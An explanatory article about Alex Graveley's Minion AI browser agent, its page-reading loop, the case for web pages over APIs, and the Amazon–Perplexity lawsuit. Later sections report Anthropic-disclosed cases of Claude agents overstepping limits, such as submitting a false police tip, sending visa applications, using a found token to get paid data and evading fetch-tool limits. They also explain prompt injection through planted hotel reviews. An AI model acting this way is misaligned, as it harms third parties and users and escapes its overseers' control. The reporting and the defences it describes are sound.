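# Alex Graveley and Minion AI: the case for agents that act in web browsers

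## From GitHub Copilot to Minion AI

Alex Graveley, a software engineer, was principal engineer and chief architect of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers as they type. He left and founded Minion AI, a startup whose software carried out tasks on the web. A user might ask it in a chat window to book a hotel, and it would open a travel site, fill in the form and return with options. Minion was an early commercial attempt at a browser agent, which is software in which a language model carries out a task by reading web pages, clicking and typing. A language model is an AI system trained on text to produce text. Because that text can include instructions for what to do next, the kind of model that finishes a line of code can also choose which button to press.

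Graveley chose to build agents that use web pages. Most companies that said they were building agents in those years instead connected a model to APIs, which let one program get data from another or trigger an action in it without using its web pages.

Nearly everything outsiders know about how Minion worked comes from Graveley himself. The fullest account is *Alex Graveley on Building Minion* (2024), an interview that the database company Chroma recorded on 3 July 2024 and released three weeks later. Graveley was running the startup at the time and had a product to promote, but he was discussing his work with another developer and spent much of the hour on things that had gone wrong.

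### Suggesting and acting

Copilot began as a completion tool. As the programmer types, the tool sends the nearby code to a model, and a possible continuation appears at the cursor as "ghost text". The programmer accepts it or keeps typing. Graveley told Chroma that he could judge whether a piece of code was right much faster than he could search for the right code himself. Completion relies on that difference. The model can be wrong quite often and still save time, because the programmer can reject a bad suggestion at a glance.

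Much of the design work went into letting developers check suggestions quickly. According to Buteau, who has compiled lessons from Graveley's interviews, the Copilot team moved from single lines to whole blocks of code because developers could tell at once whether a block did what they meant. The team also worked to reduce network delays region by region, since a suggestion is useless if it arrives after the programmer has typed past the spot.

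A programmer using Copilot can ignore a bad completion and lose nothing. An agent doesn't wait for the person to accept each step. It acts, looks at what has changed, and acts again, and the person sees the outcome or gets a question at certain points along the way. An early error can therefore affect everything after it. If the agent puts the wrong dates into a hotel form, every later page shows rooms for those dates, and the last click may spend money on a booking that the traveller has to phone the hotel to fix.

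In practice, there is no sharp line between copilots and agents. In a discussion published by the venture firm a16z, one speaker thought it was easier to define degrees of agentic behaviour than to define an agent. He noted, though, that people often don't use the word "agent" for a pure copilot, where the user goes back and forth with the model on a task. Coding tools have become more agentic since Graveley's time at GitHub. The programmer Simon Willison uses "coding agents" for systems in which a model writes code and other tools then compile, run or test it in a loop.

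### The 2016 assistant system

Graveley had wanted software that acts since well before Copilot. CryptoSlate's *Alex Graveley* describes his earlier career, but a notice on the page assigns copyright in the text to Graveley, so it is probably closer to a résumé than to reporting. He started in open-source software in 1997 with the GNOME desktop project. At VMware he was technical lead for Workstation 6.0. In 2011 he co-founded Hackpad, a wiki that several people could edit at once, and after Dropbox bought it in March 2014 he led the work that turned it into Dropbox Paper. From January 2016 to July 2017 he was an engineer at Magic, Inc., where he built his first AI application.

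Magic's customers chatted with human assistants, who went online to manage the customers' email and calendars, buy things and pay bills. Graveley's software ran the conversation so far through a model and showed the assistant a suggested reply, which the assistant could edit or ignore. He found that the suggestions also trained inexperienced assistants, for example by showing them how to stay polite with a rude customer or how to promise an answer within the hour.

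The model was a sequence-to-sequence model, which learns to turn one piece of text into another, as in translation from English to French. Graveley realized that both texts could be in the same language, so the model could take a chat as input and produce a reply. The transformer, the design behind current language models, appeared about a year later.

Graveley told Chroma that he could not work out how to make the software interact with the real world. It took in chat and produced chat, while a human assistant handled the bills and purchases in the browser. The 2016 system therefore worked the way Copilot would four years later, with software making suggestions and a person who understood the work deciding whether to use them. Graveley learned a good deal about which errands people want done and where those errands get complicated, but he still lacked the half of the product that would carry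 them out.

He then dropped the problem until 2020, because everyone around him in AI seemed to have a doctorate and he decided that he could not make progress without one in mathematics. "I should have just stuck with it," he said in 2024. In between he worked on MobileCoin, a cryptocurrency for the messaging app Signal, and before that on hCaptcha, a test that websites use to tell people from bots. hCaptcha was also a marketplace in which people labelled images for companies that needed training data, which made it relevant to his later work on Minion, which would depend heavily on labelled examples.

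### Why he left Copilot

Graveley joined GitHub, the code-hosting service owned by Microsoft, in April 2020. When a chance came up to work with OpenAI, then little known, he asked for it, and by his account nobody else wanted it. Most people at the company thought AI applications never worked because they performed badly, did something too narrow to matter, or couldn't make money. The team was tiny, and Sequoia Capital's *GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke on Building Copilot* also credits a small team with the product. Credit for Copilot is shared. Chroma calls Graveley its creator, while Porchlight Books' *Albert Ziegler* describes Ziegler as the founding engineer who designed its system for composing prompts.

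Copilot was a success, and the description of *What's Beyond GitHub Copilot?*, a No Priors podcast episode with Graveley, calls Copilot the most leaned-upon analogy for every new AI startup, with a "Copilot" for finance, sales, marketing and so on. While other founders were copying the arrangement in which a person approves each suggestion, Graveley, Copilot's chief architect, was leaving to build something that would work without most of those approvals.

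He gave Chroma three reasons for going once Copilot had reached general release, and they deserve different amounts of trust.

The oldest motive for Minion was Graveley's ambition to build it. He called it "this old idea", which he had tried with humans at the browser, and said he had wanted to tackle it for years. His biography, which includes the job at Magic, supports this, and the notes to the No Priors episode list a passage on why he had always wanted to make bots that did things for people. All of this ultimately comes from Graveley, but there is little reason to doubt it, because the job predates Minion by seven years and his story stays the same across tellings.

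He also said that the models were finally good enough, by which he seems to have meant good enough to start improving. This is harder to assess, because he named no test of web tasks that a model had passed by early 2023. But at Copilot he had seen the share of functions the model wrote correctly rise from under a tenth to well over half in about a year, and someone who has watched that happen will tolerate a bad first version. He told Chroma that very few people can look at 5% performance and believe that it will reach 70 or 80%, and he plainly counted himself among them.

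The third reason is technical. A model reads text in tokens, which are often only a few characters long, and its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. A modest window is enough for code completion, because most of the relevant information is in the lines near the cursor. Web pages can require a much larger one. Graveley estimated that a page on a large site such as Amazon is half a megabyte. At four characters per token, a common rule of thumb, that is roughly 125,000 tokens, not counting the conversation with the user. A model that can't fit the whole page in its context window has to choose an action based on only parts of the page.

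Graveley said that context windows were "just starting to be large enough" when he left, but his account of Minion's first version suggests that they were still too small. Whole pages did not fit, so the company had to pull out the buttons and entry fields and have the model choose among them in batches, which he said "sucks". Longer windows arrived soon afterwards and made the product work a lot better. By July 2024 he no longer considered window length an obstacle. His reason therefore holds up as a forecast, though he started the company slightly before the technology could support it. Window length was also never the only difficulty. The developer site Code with Andrea warns that coding agents often get worse towards the end of a long session, missing instructions and repeating work, even when there is room left in the window.

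### The company

According to CryptoSlate, Graveley's job at GitHub ended in December 2022, and he became Minion's chief executive in March 2023. March 2023 is the best available date for the company's founding, although it may have been legally formed earlier or later.

Minion began in stealth, meaning that the company built its product without showing it to the public. The secrecy was fairly relaxed, as the description of the No Priors episode calls Minion a project in stealth but gives its name and Twitter account. A waiting list came next. E2B's *Minion AI*, an undated entry in a directory of agents, lists the product as "in waitlist stage". That entry may be out of date, and in the Chroma interview Graveley referred to a model that the company ran in production, so some people were presumably using it. He gave no user or revenue figures.

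He did call Minion a small company, and explained some of its technical choices by the need to save time and money. Only one colleague's name is easy to find. LittleSis, a user-edited database of business and political connections, lists Alex Tseng at Minion and as a co-founder of Ares Industries. Fortune (2024) reported that Tseng and Devan Plantamura launched Ares that August to build small, cheap anti-ship missiles, and that it was the first weapons maker backed by the startup incubator Y Combinator. The Fortune report does not mention Minion, so LittleSis is the only source linking Tseng to Minion. If the listing is right, one of Minion's few known staff had moved to another company within weeks of the interview's release.

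Minion's funding is less clear. LittleSis names one owner apart from the founder, the venture firm Conviction. Minion would have suited the firm, which Sarah Guo founded in 2022 to invest in AI companies and which, according to AI Engineer's *Conviction*, backs startups early, often as their first investor. But Minion is not among the five holdings that AI Engineer names, nor among the eighteen companies in Startups Gallery's *Top Startups Backed by Conviction Capital*. Neither list is Conviction's own, and lists of "top" investments tend to leave out startups that have closed, so the absence proves little. Conviction does not appear to have publicly confirmed a stake, and no amount is public. A stake would be relevant to the No Priors episode, because Conviction produces that podcast and Guo hosts it, so she would have been interviewing the head of a company in which her firm had money.

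The public record does not show how Minion ended. PremierAlts' *Alex Graveley*, a page in an investor database, refers to his time as Minion's chief executive in the past tense and calls him the founder of another firm, Beatnik Software. It gives no dates and does not mention a sale or a shutdown. According to Buteau's summary, Graveley's later writing is about agents that take on large software projects, where he thinks their human supervisors' attention becomes the bottleneck.

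Buteau also reports, citing Graveley's résumé, that he went on to work on Comet, the web browser of the AI search company Perplexity. This account is second-hand and leaves open what he did there and whether anything from Minion went with him, but the job would fit with his earlier work. AI Agent Index's *Comet* gives the browser's release date as 9 July 2025 and quotes Perplexity as distinguishing assistants, which focus on explaining, from agents, which focus on "doing and executing". Perplexity advertised Comet for sorting out inboxes, ordering groceries, managing finances and planning holidays. Apart from planning holidays, these are nearly the same tasks that Magic's human assistants were doing by hand in 2016.

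## Why Graveley chose web pages over APIs

Most companies making agents in 2024 built them on APIs. Graveley told Chroma that the developer of such an agent gathers a set of APIs, and the model picks one to call. The software then adds the result to the prompt, the text the model works from, and the model picks again. Graveley expected this kind of agent to get stuck on errands that no API fully covered.

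### The argument

Each API covers only part of what a service does. A hotel chain might have one API for searching rooms and another for taking payment, but a guest who wants to add a cot has to use the website. Graveley complained that someone has to find each of these gaps and write the missing code by hand.

Websites have fewer gaps than APIs because customers need them to get things done. "If you can do it, it's on the web, more or less," Graveley said. Websites also tend to offer several ways to do the same thing. A shopper who can't find a product in the store's menus can use the search box or arrive from a search engine. An agent on a website can likewise try another way when one fails, whereas an agent with two APIs has to fit the request into one of them.

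An agent that handles web pages in general could work on sites its developers had never looked at. Graveley called this a hunch, though he had some early evidence that training on one shop helped on others. He was most excited about what it would mean for the "long tail", the huge number of little-visited sites for which no developer will write individual connectors.

Graveley gave two examples. In one, the agent lands on "a random lawyer's website" and has to fill in a form, or first has to find the form. A small law firm won't publish an API for its contact page, so the agent has to use the page itself. In the other, the agent has looked in all the obvious places for a restaurant's opening hours and hasn't found them. "So what do I do?" Graveley asked, and left the question open. The restaurant example is weaker than it looks, because the hours may not be online at all, and then the agent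 has to recognise that it should stop looking. Still, a person would try a map listing or a review site, and a browser agent can do the same.

Graveley contrasted this with function calling, which Apple was attempting on its devices. Developers give the model a list of functions, and the model chooses one and fills in the details. It only has to choose among known functions of the apps the user has installed, which Graveley called "a constrained space". This makes the choice easier, but it also excludes the lawyer's form.

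Graveley was less sure that the web would stay as it was. When his interviewer said that one could imagine a future in which the web just goes away, he answered, "Yep. I think they're related," and moved on to Apple. He agreed only briefly, but the possibility matters for his argument. If customers mostly send software to deal with businesses, the businesses have less reason to maintain pages for people to read, and the web may no longer include everything a person can do.

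### The case for APIs

People who sell browser agents make some of the best arguments for APIs. In *David Mlcoch, co-founder & CEO of Asteroid, on browser automation*, Asplund interviewed Mlcoch, whose startup runs such agents for insurers and healthcare firms. He advised, "If you can use APIs, use APIs," because browser agents were slow, inefficient and expensive. He recalled waiting ten seconds for each action by Operator, the browser agent that OpenAI released in early 2025. At that speed, a 20-step task takes more than three minutes.

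Batra (2026) presented a browser-agent model named Navigator in the talk *Computer-use models will agentify the web, not APIs*. He began with a task for which he would not use a browser agent, finding a business-class flight from Miami to Palma de Mallorca in August. Flight aggregators already accept the route and dates as parameters and return structured data, and the buttons an agent would click in Google's flight search exist only to produce such a request. Batra put the cost of a browser task of 20 to 30 steps at about $0.80 with Navigator, which is still a lot for looking up a flight, and $2.30 with a competitor he did not clearly identify.

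API results are also easier to check. An API might return a stock count of zero for a product, while a visitor to a web page may have to infer that it is out of stock. In one of Batra's examples, a shop sells osmium cubes in several sizes from a drop-down list. Sizes that are out of stock are grey and can't be clicked, but the text of the list never mentions stock. A person understands this at once, but software that reads only the text would find the product's name without detecting which sizes are out of stock.

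Using web pages instead of APIs also raises the question of consent. A company that publishes an API decides what outsiders may do with it, usually gives each of them a key, and can cancel the key. Both sides know who is acting and on what terms. An agent that uses the website has no such agreement with the company, which may not even know that it is dealing with software.

Newer tools have also weakened Graveley's complaint about filling gaps by hand. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives language models a standard way to find and call outside tools, and WebMCP extends the idea to functions that a web page can offer to an agent. Coding agents can now write much of the connecting code that Graveley expected developers to write.

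Neither development helps where there is nothing to connect to. Mlcoch described MCP as a layer on top of an API, so the API has to exist first. Batra made a similar point about coding agents. A coding agent might well write an API for a school district's purchasing records if it had free access to the district's software, but writing the code doesn't get anyone that access or persuade the district to run the API. This is a better argument than Graveley's own because it still holds if programming gets cheaper. The case for using a good API is overwhelming when it covers the whole task, so Graveley's case depends on how often no such API exists.

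### Restaurants, school districts and old business software

To illustrate the limits of APIs, Batra checked three restaurants' websites to see whether their menus had gluten-free dishes. The first had its menu on the page as German text, which a multilingual model can read. The second kept it in a PDF behind a "Menu" button. The third was a Spanish site full of photographs, where the visitor had to find the link "Nuestra carta" ("our menu") and open a gallery of blurry images, one for each page. ChatGPT struggled to read the text in those images even after Batra had downloaded them. None of the restaurants had the dietary database that an API would need, so someone would have to create that data before an API could answer the question.

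His second case was a supplier who wanted to know which school districts were buying laptops. He estimated that there were 15,000 to 20,000 districts to check. Ithaca's schools had a purchasing portal that an agent could navigate. Another district put its tenders three menus deep, in a scanned PDF with no machine-readable text. A third released the information only in response to a formal records request. Staff there scanned the request email, uploaded the scan to Google Drive and attached the relevant documents.

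These examples support Graveley's main point, since such organisations are unlikely to offer APIs soon. The third district also shows why his claim that everything is on the web needs the qualifier "more or less". A browser agent could perhaps send the records request, but it would then have to wait for a clerk.

Batra chose his examples to make a case and gave no success rate for them. He reported that on the Online-Mind2Web benchmark, human judges found Navigator right on about 97% of tasks, with eight failures in 300. The tasks took roughly 30 to 50 steps each, and he thought the test had become too easy. Browser agents could not have come close to this result when Graveley started Minion in 2023, and it refutes the objection that they can't handle websites at all. It is less clear how well they handle obscure sites with scanned documents.

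Browser agents are also used with old business software. Mlcoch told Asplund about clinics that use AI voice agents to answer the phone. The voice agent can take down the caller's name and preferred time, but the appointment has to go into a scheduling system that "never needed to have an API", because a receptionist had always typed it in. Asteroid's browser agent logs in and enters the appointment. Insurance quotes pose a similar problem. A broker's form may have 150 questions, and some answers lead to new questions that the customer's information doesn't answer.

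This is good evidence that APIs are missing even where there is money to pay for them, but weaker evidence for the general-purpose agent that Graveley wanted. A broker uses the same few portals thousands of times, and Asteroid sets up its agents for each job, watches where they go wrong and revises their instructions with the customer. Mlcoch also described models that write an automation script while they work, so that the software can reuse it the next time. Work that repeats often enough starts to look like API work again, because the software follows a fixed procedure instead of having a model study the page each time.

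Mlcoch and Batra both combine the two approaches. Asteroid lets other AI systems call its browser agents through MCP, as if the old portal had an API. Batra expects the same arrangement across the web, with a program sending a request and getting structured data back while a browser agent does the clicking out of sight. Graveley presented web pages and APIs as rival foundations for an agent, but the choice may make little difference to the program that requests the hotel booking.

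### Products that closed

Two of the best-known browser agents did not last as separate products. Google closed Project Mariner, its experimental agent for Chrome, in May 2026. OpenAI closed Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in, that August.

The ability to operate web pages did not depend on Google's Mariner or OpenAI's Atlas, so what happened to those products does not settle whether the method works. In May 2025, Google announced that it was bringing Mariner's abilities to the API for its Gemini models and to AI Mode, the conversational part of its search engine. OpenAI put a browser agent into ChatGPT in July 2025, three months before it launched Atlas, and the agent mode in Atlas drew on that earlier work.

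The same happened to Operator. According to Mlcoch, OpenAI folded it into the ChatGPT agent within months and added a faster browser that works on a page's text, because the original's use of screenshots was slow and expensive. Investors had told Mlcoch that Operator would put his company out of business, but he was still selling browser agents when he spoke to Asplund, after Operator was gone.

The closures cast more doubt on companies like Minion than on Graveley's argument. A startup whose only product is a browser agent has to persuade people to open one more app, while Google and OpenAI can add the same ability to products people already use every day.

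### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Graveley's argument covered what an agent can do on a website but not whether the website's owner has to allow it. That question reached a US court in November 2025, when Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, the browser Graveley reportedly went on to work on.

According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon had first complained a year earlier, in November 2024, about "Buy with Pro", which bought goods for Perplexity's subscribers through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon alleges in its complaint that Perplexity agreed to stop using agents in the store until the companies reached terms, and then broke that agreement.

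Comet works through the customer's own account. When a user asks its assistant to find something on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and to stay out of the parts of the site that need a login. Agents usually identify themselves in the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the browser. Perplexity chose not to identify the assistant there, so Amazon had no simple way to tell Comet from a human shopper and block it.

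Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order in force while a case goes on. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that she found Amazon likely to win because Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Her order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's protected systems and told the company to delete the customer data the agents had collected there. The order never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported a week later.

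On 4 August the appeals court cancelled the injunction. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) wrote that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers. The statute punishes a person or company that enters a computer system without authorisation, and the assistant is a tool. Perplexity's servers exchange screenshots and instructions with the user's computer, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon directly. In Smith's view, the user accesses Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. He added that Amazon's reading of a criminal law could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity break in.

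Amazon's reply has some merit. Perplexity's servers choose the assistant's steps, and Perplexity itself had said that the assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper". Amazon also had a precedent from 2016, when the same court held Power Ventures liable for sending messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook had told the company to stop. Smith answered that the court had assumed access in that case without discussing it. He was also unimpressed by Amazon's evidence of harm. Amazon feared that the assistant might miss the best price or delivery option, which he thought was a rather abstract injury. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

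Smith limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" on the facts before him and said that it did not create a new legal regime for AI agents. Much of his reasoning depends on the browser running on the customer's machine. Asteroid and Navigator can run browsers in the cloud, where a company's computers contact the website directly, and a court might rule differently in that case. Smith also noted in a footnote that Amazon can still control access through its terms of service.

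Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", as MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reported. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers showed. When Amazon filed the complaint, no court order barred Comet from its store.

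The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from it. Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could not see passwords. An Amazon spokesperson compared such agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision on whether to take part.

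Graveley's argument that an agent can do whatever a person can do on a website holds only while the site's owner lets the agent in, and the owners best able to keep agents out are the large stores where people most want to send them. APIs would not have solved Perplexity's problem, though. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that the company's AI products could not enter the store, and a business that bars an agent from its website is unlikely to build an API for it. Other companies see agents as customers. Mlcoch told Asplund that DoorDash, the food delivery service, was working to make its site easier for browser agents to use because they place orders.

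## How Minion worked and when it stopped to ask

Graveley used a hotel booking to explain Minion to Chroma. The user types into a search box that they want to book a hotel. The model finds a link for hotel bookings and clicks it, which opens Expedia. (In another version, the agent searches Google first and then opens Expedia, Booking.com or whichever site the user names.) The software pulls in the content of Expedia's page and works out which parts are useful. The page has fields for a date and a location, which the user hasn't given, so Minion asks for them in the chat. Once the user answers, it fills in the form and presents some options. It then takes the chosen booking as far as payment, where the user can pay or tell it to do something else.

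### The control loop

Graveley told Chroma that he had "very strong opinions" about keeping such systems simple. All the steps of the booking come from one repeated procedure, the control loop, which looks roughly like this:

```
repeat:
    page   = snapshot of the current web page
    chat   = snapshot of the conversation so far
    action = the model's choice, given page and chat

    if action is a click:       click that link or button
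    if action is a form entry:  fill in that field
    if action is a reply:       send it to the user and stop
```

The loop starts again when the user answers. Minion had a few other actions, but Graveley called these the crux of it.

According to Buteau, Graveley had said on the No Priors podcast that an agent can break a complex task into a list of steps. The loop he described to Chroma doesn't depend on such a list. On each pass, the model uses the request, its earlier clicks and the current page to work out how far the booking has got. This helps when a site does something unexpected, such as covering the form with a pop-up. The pop-up appears in the next snapshot and the model can close it, while a script written in advance might keep trying to fill in a field it can't reach.

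The drawback is that the software has to read the page again before every action, and in 2023 the pages were too big.

### Three ways to read a page

A large shop's web page could be about 125,000 tokens long, but the standard version of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could take in only about 8,000. Minion went through three designs to work within this limit.

Minion's engineers began by extracting the buttons and entry fields from a page and having the model rank them. The agent then acted on the top-ranked control. Even the list of controls was often too long for one call to the model, so the software presented 10 or 20 at a time. For a page with 200 controls in batches of 20, the model would need ten calls to pick the best control from each batch and one more to choose among those ten. At eleven calls per action, a booking that takes 15 clicks and form entries would need 165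 calls.

The bigger problem was that the controls were separated from the page content around them. A page of search results might have 40 hotels, each with a button labelled "Select". Without the hotel names and prices, the model has 40 identical buttons to choose from. Graveley compared this to judging sentences in isolation instead of reading them in an article.

Splitting the controls into batches makes the problem worse. A batch with only the cookie notice and the newsletter box must still send one of them to the final, while a batch with both the location field and the date field can send only one. Graveley's interviewer added that a model's preferences may be inconsistent. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the winner depends on how the software happened to group the controls.

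When models with longer context windows came out, Minion switched to compressing the DOM, the browser's structured representation of a page's text, links, buttons and fields. Graveley didn't list what his team cut, but much of a typical page is styling, tracking code and machine-generated names that don't help a model choose which button to press. Removing 90% of a 125,000-token page would leave 12,500 tokens. The model could then read each button next to the hotel it belonged to and choose an action in one call.

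The team also used the compressed pages to learn which parts of a large page mattered. Over time they collected enough examples to build the design Minion was using by July 2024. In that design, the software looked at the entire page, picked out the important parts and sent only those to the model that chose the action. Graveley compared the earlier stages to the scaffolding that holds up an arch until the keystone is in place. The engineers still sometimes had to add a hint about what an unusual control did, though he said this had become rarer.

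Selecting parts of a page keeps the model's input short, but a mistake in the selection is hard to detect later. If the software leaves out the notice that a room is non-refundable, the model choosing the action can't warn the user.

Browser Use, an open-source library for building browser agents that appeared later in 2024, is closer to Minion's compressed pages. It turns the DOM into a text outline that keeps the visible wording and numbers each link, button and field, so the model can select one by its number. The hotel's name stays near its button, and developers don't need to collect examples of which parts of a page matter. A text outline can still miss information that a page shows only visually, such as the greyed-out sizes in Batra's osmium shop, but Browser Use can also send the model a screenshot.

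### No test for "done"

The interviewer asked Graveley how the model determines that it has finished. Minion didn't have to determine this. The agent would "do stuff until we ask the user a question", or until it sent some other message, and then stop. After a booking, it might congratulate the user and ask whether they needed anything else. Graveley said it was up to the user whether to continue. If they wanted a flight too, the same loop started again.

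Minion did not have to certify that a task had succeeded, which would have been difficult. A travel site might show "request received" before the hotel has accepted the booking, or take the payment and then fail to load the confirmation page. An agent that had to certify success would need to recognise such cases on every site it visited. Minion's developers judged success and failure outside the live product.

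The user has to do the checking instead. A message that wrongly reports a booking stops the loop just as a correct one does, and a traveller who doesn't look for the confirmation email may only discover the mistake at the hotel's front desk. Relying on the user is reasonable for a hotel room, since the traveller would probably want to see the confirmation anyway, but less so for an errand whose result the user never sees, such as cancelling a subscription.

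Minion's frequent stops also suited the way people make requests. Graveley's team at Copilot had tried having programmers describe what they wanted before the model generated it, and found that people generally don't think that far ahead. "You have to extract it from them," he said of Minion's users. A traveller may not realise that breakfast matters until one hotel includes it and another charges $30.

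But each question takes some of the time the agent is meant to save, and Minion stored too few earlier answers to avoid many questions. It kept some basic details, such as the user's name and email address. Graveley had thought about extracting facts from each conversation and layering them over those already stored, but he doubted that this matched how people behave. Someone might fly Southwest within one part of the United States and prefer another airline overseas, so a stored entry of "airline: Southwest" would be wrong for some trips. Graveley said he didn't yet know how to handle this.

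To ask, the model must also detect that it is missing information. Early versions of Minion often made up a name or an email address and carried on.

### The check before payment

A card payment is usually the hardest step of a booking to undo, so it is a sensible place to stop and ask the user. In Graveley's description, asking is one of the replies the model can produce. Clicking "Pay now" is the same kind of action as clicking "Search", and he didn't mention any separate software that would block the payment until the user agreed. Minion may have had some, but the loop he described depends on the model detecting that it has reached the payment step.

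Google's agent for Chrome must ask for confirmation before a wider range of actions. According to the security design Google published in December 2025, the agent must ask before it completes a purchase, sends a message or signs in with a saved password, and before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical records. An agent that asked only before payments could message a user's employer without asking, and such a message can do more damage than a hotel booking.

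A confirmation also depends on the user's ability to judge what they are approving. Copilot could rely on programmers to check its suggestions because the code was right in front of them. A traveller can likewise check the dates, hotel and price in a few seconds. But they would have to repeat the search themselves to tell whether the agent overlooked a cheaper room, and if the agent missed a resort fee further down the page, the fee won't be in the summary they approve. Asking more often doesn't solve this, because people who get a request every few clicks soon start approving without reading.

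### The false police tip

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed several cases in which its Claude agents went ahead when they should have stopped. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool.

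The best-known case came from a test in which a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's tip, which included a claim to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July.

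Anthropic's instructions told the model never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny reported that they "did not rule out form submissions". The model could therefore have followed these prohibitions quite closely and still sent a false statement to the police. A check before payment would not have stopped it, because sending a tip is free. Chrome's rule about sending messages might have stopped it, if the software had classified a tip form as a message.

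Anthropic thought the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. That seems plausible given the task, but the police could not have known that from the tip. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the department learned of the incident only when Anthropic told it in October. Officers then found the tip marked as spam in the website's records and confirmed that it had never reached the police. Anthropic did not notice the incident until 28 September, and the department called the delay "unacceptable".

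Fortune also mentions a model that submitted forms to a government website "instead of stopping before submission". Anthropic didn't name the site. It may have been the State Department's, since *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that an Anthropic test model had sent the department 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. White House officials responded that AI companies must report and fix such incidents, but didn't say what would happen to a company that failed to.

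Anthropic described most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. In Minion's loop, an agent that gets stuck is supposed to message the user. In one of Anthropic's cases, a researcher was using Claude Mythos 5 for a statistics project. According to Bot Mutiny, the model found an access token on a state agency's public dashboard and used it to get data that the agency charges for. A rule that the agent must ask before paying would not have prevented this, because the model got the data without paying.

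These cases came from tests and internal work, and some involved running code or calling servers directly, which an agent limited to clicking and typing couldn't do. They don't show how often a consumer product with a user at the keyboard would do the same. Anthropic reported minimal real-world impact, but it wasn't willing to rely much on the model to stop itself. It cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked, and it built software to block such actions from outside the model. When Anthropic tested that software on the cases it had described, all of them were blocked.

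### Instructions hidden in web pages

Unlike the Philadelphia tip, prompt injection involves an attacker, who plants text in a web page or message that the agent mistakes for instructions. Minion's loop gave the model the page and the chat together, so a hotel review could appear in the same input as the user's request. An attacker could write a review telling any AI assistant that reads it to choose a particular hotel, or to enter the user's email address in a form on another site.

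The payment check would give the user a chance to reject the wrong hotel. It would not protect the email address, because the agent fills in fields between messages without asking. An injected instruction could also affect the wording of the confirmation, since the model that has read the malicious page also writes to the user. Google tries to limit this in Chrome with a second model, which compares each proposed action with the user's goal but cannot read the page's text.

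In tests Anthropic published in 2025 on its own browser agent, safeguards made these attacks succeed much less often but did not stop them all. Even a low success rate can be useful to an attacker, because one planted review may reach every agent that opens the page. If 10,000 agents read it and 1% follow its instructions, the attacker controls 100 of them. Fixed rules can have gaps too. Willison (2026) described how Ayush Paul found a loophole in the restrictions on which web addresses Anthropic's ordinary chat assistant could open.

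Confirmations are therefore most useful for a few serious steps that the user can easily understand. Between those steps, an agent's safety depends on limiting what it can access and do, regardless of the instructions on a page.

### Graveley on misuse

Graveley discussed the dangers of AI on No Priors while Minion was still in stealth. According to Buteau's summary of the episode, he was more immediately worried about malicious people using AI than about AI itself killing humanity, though he appreciated that others were studying existential risks. Buteau also reports that he supported stress-testing society's defences, including better detection of spam and automated impersonation. No Priors' own description of the episode confirms that stress-testing came up but doesn't give his position, so this account of his views is second-hand.

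Prompt injection fits his worry well, though the malicious person needn't be the agent's user. An attacker can put instructions in a hotel review and wait for other people's agents to read it. The Philadelphia tip fits less well, because nobody involved meant any harm. A company was testing a model on random web pages and had given it incomplete instructions.

His proposed remedy covers both cases better than his description of the threat does, since a spam filter can catch a false tip whether it came from a criminal or a careless test. The tip site passed an unplanned stress test of this kind when the message was marked as spam. But the test was easy, because there was only one message, and it was vague and had no contact details. Someone who wanted to mislead the police could have an agent send hundreds of tips, each with a name, a phone number and details from news reports of the case.

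## Why long tasks failed and how Graveley tried to fix them

Every click or form entry Minion made was a separate decision by a language model, which could be wrong. Graveley told Chroma that if a system chains together model calls that are each right about 90% of the time, "by the end, you've got slop". He used the 90% figure to illustrate how quickly small errors add up, and gave no figure for Minion itself.

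### Compounding errors

Suppose that each step of a task succeeds with probability p, that one failed step ruins the task, and that the result of one step doesn't change the odds of the next. The chance of completing n steps is then p^n. At 90% per step, an agent completes a ten-step task 35% of the time and a twenty-step task 12% of the time. To complete ten steps 90% of the time, it needs about 99% per step, so its developers must eliminate about nine in ten of its errors.

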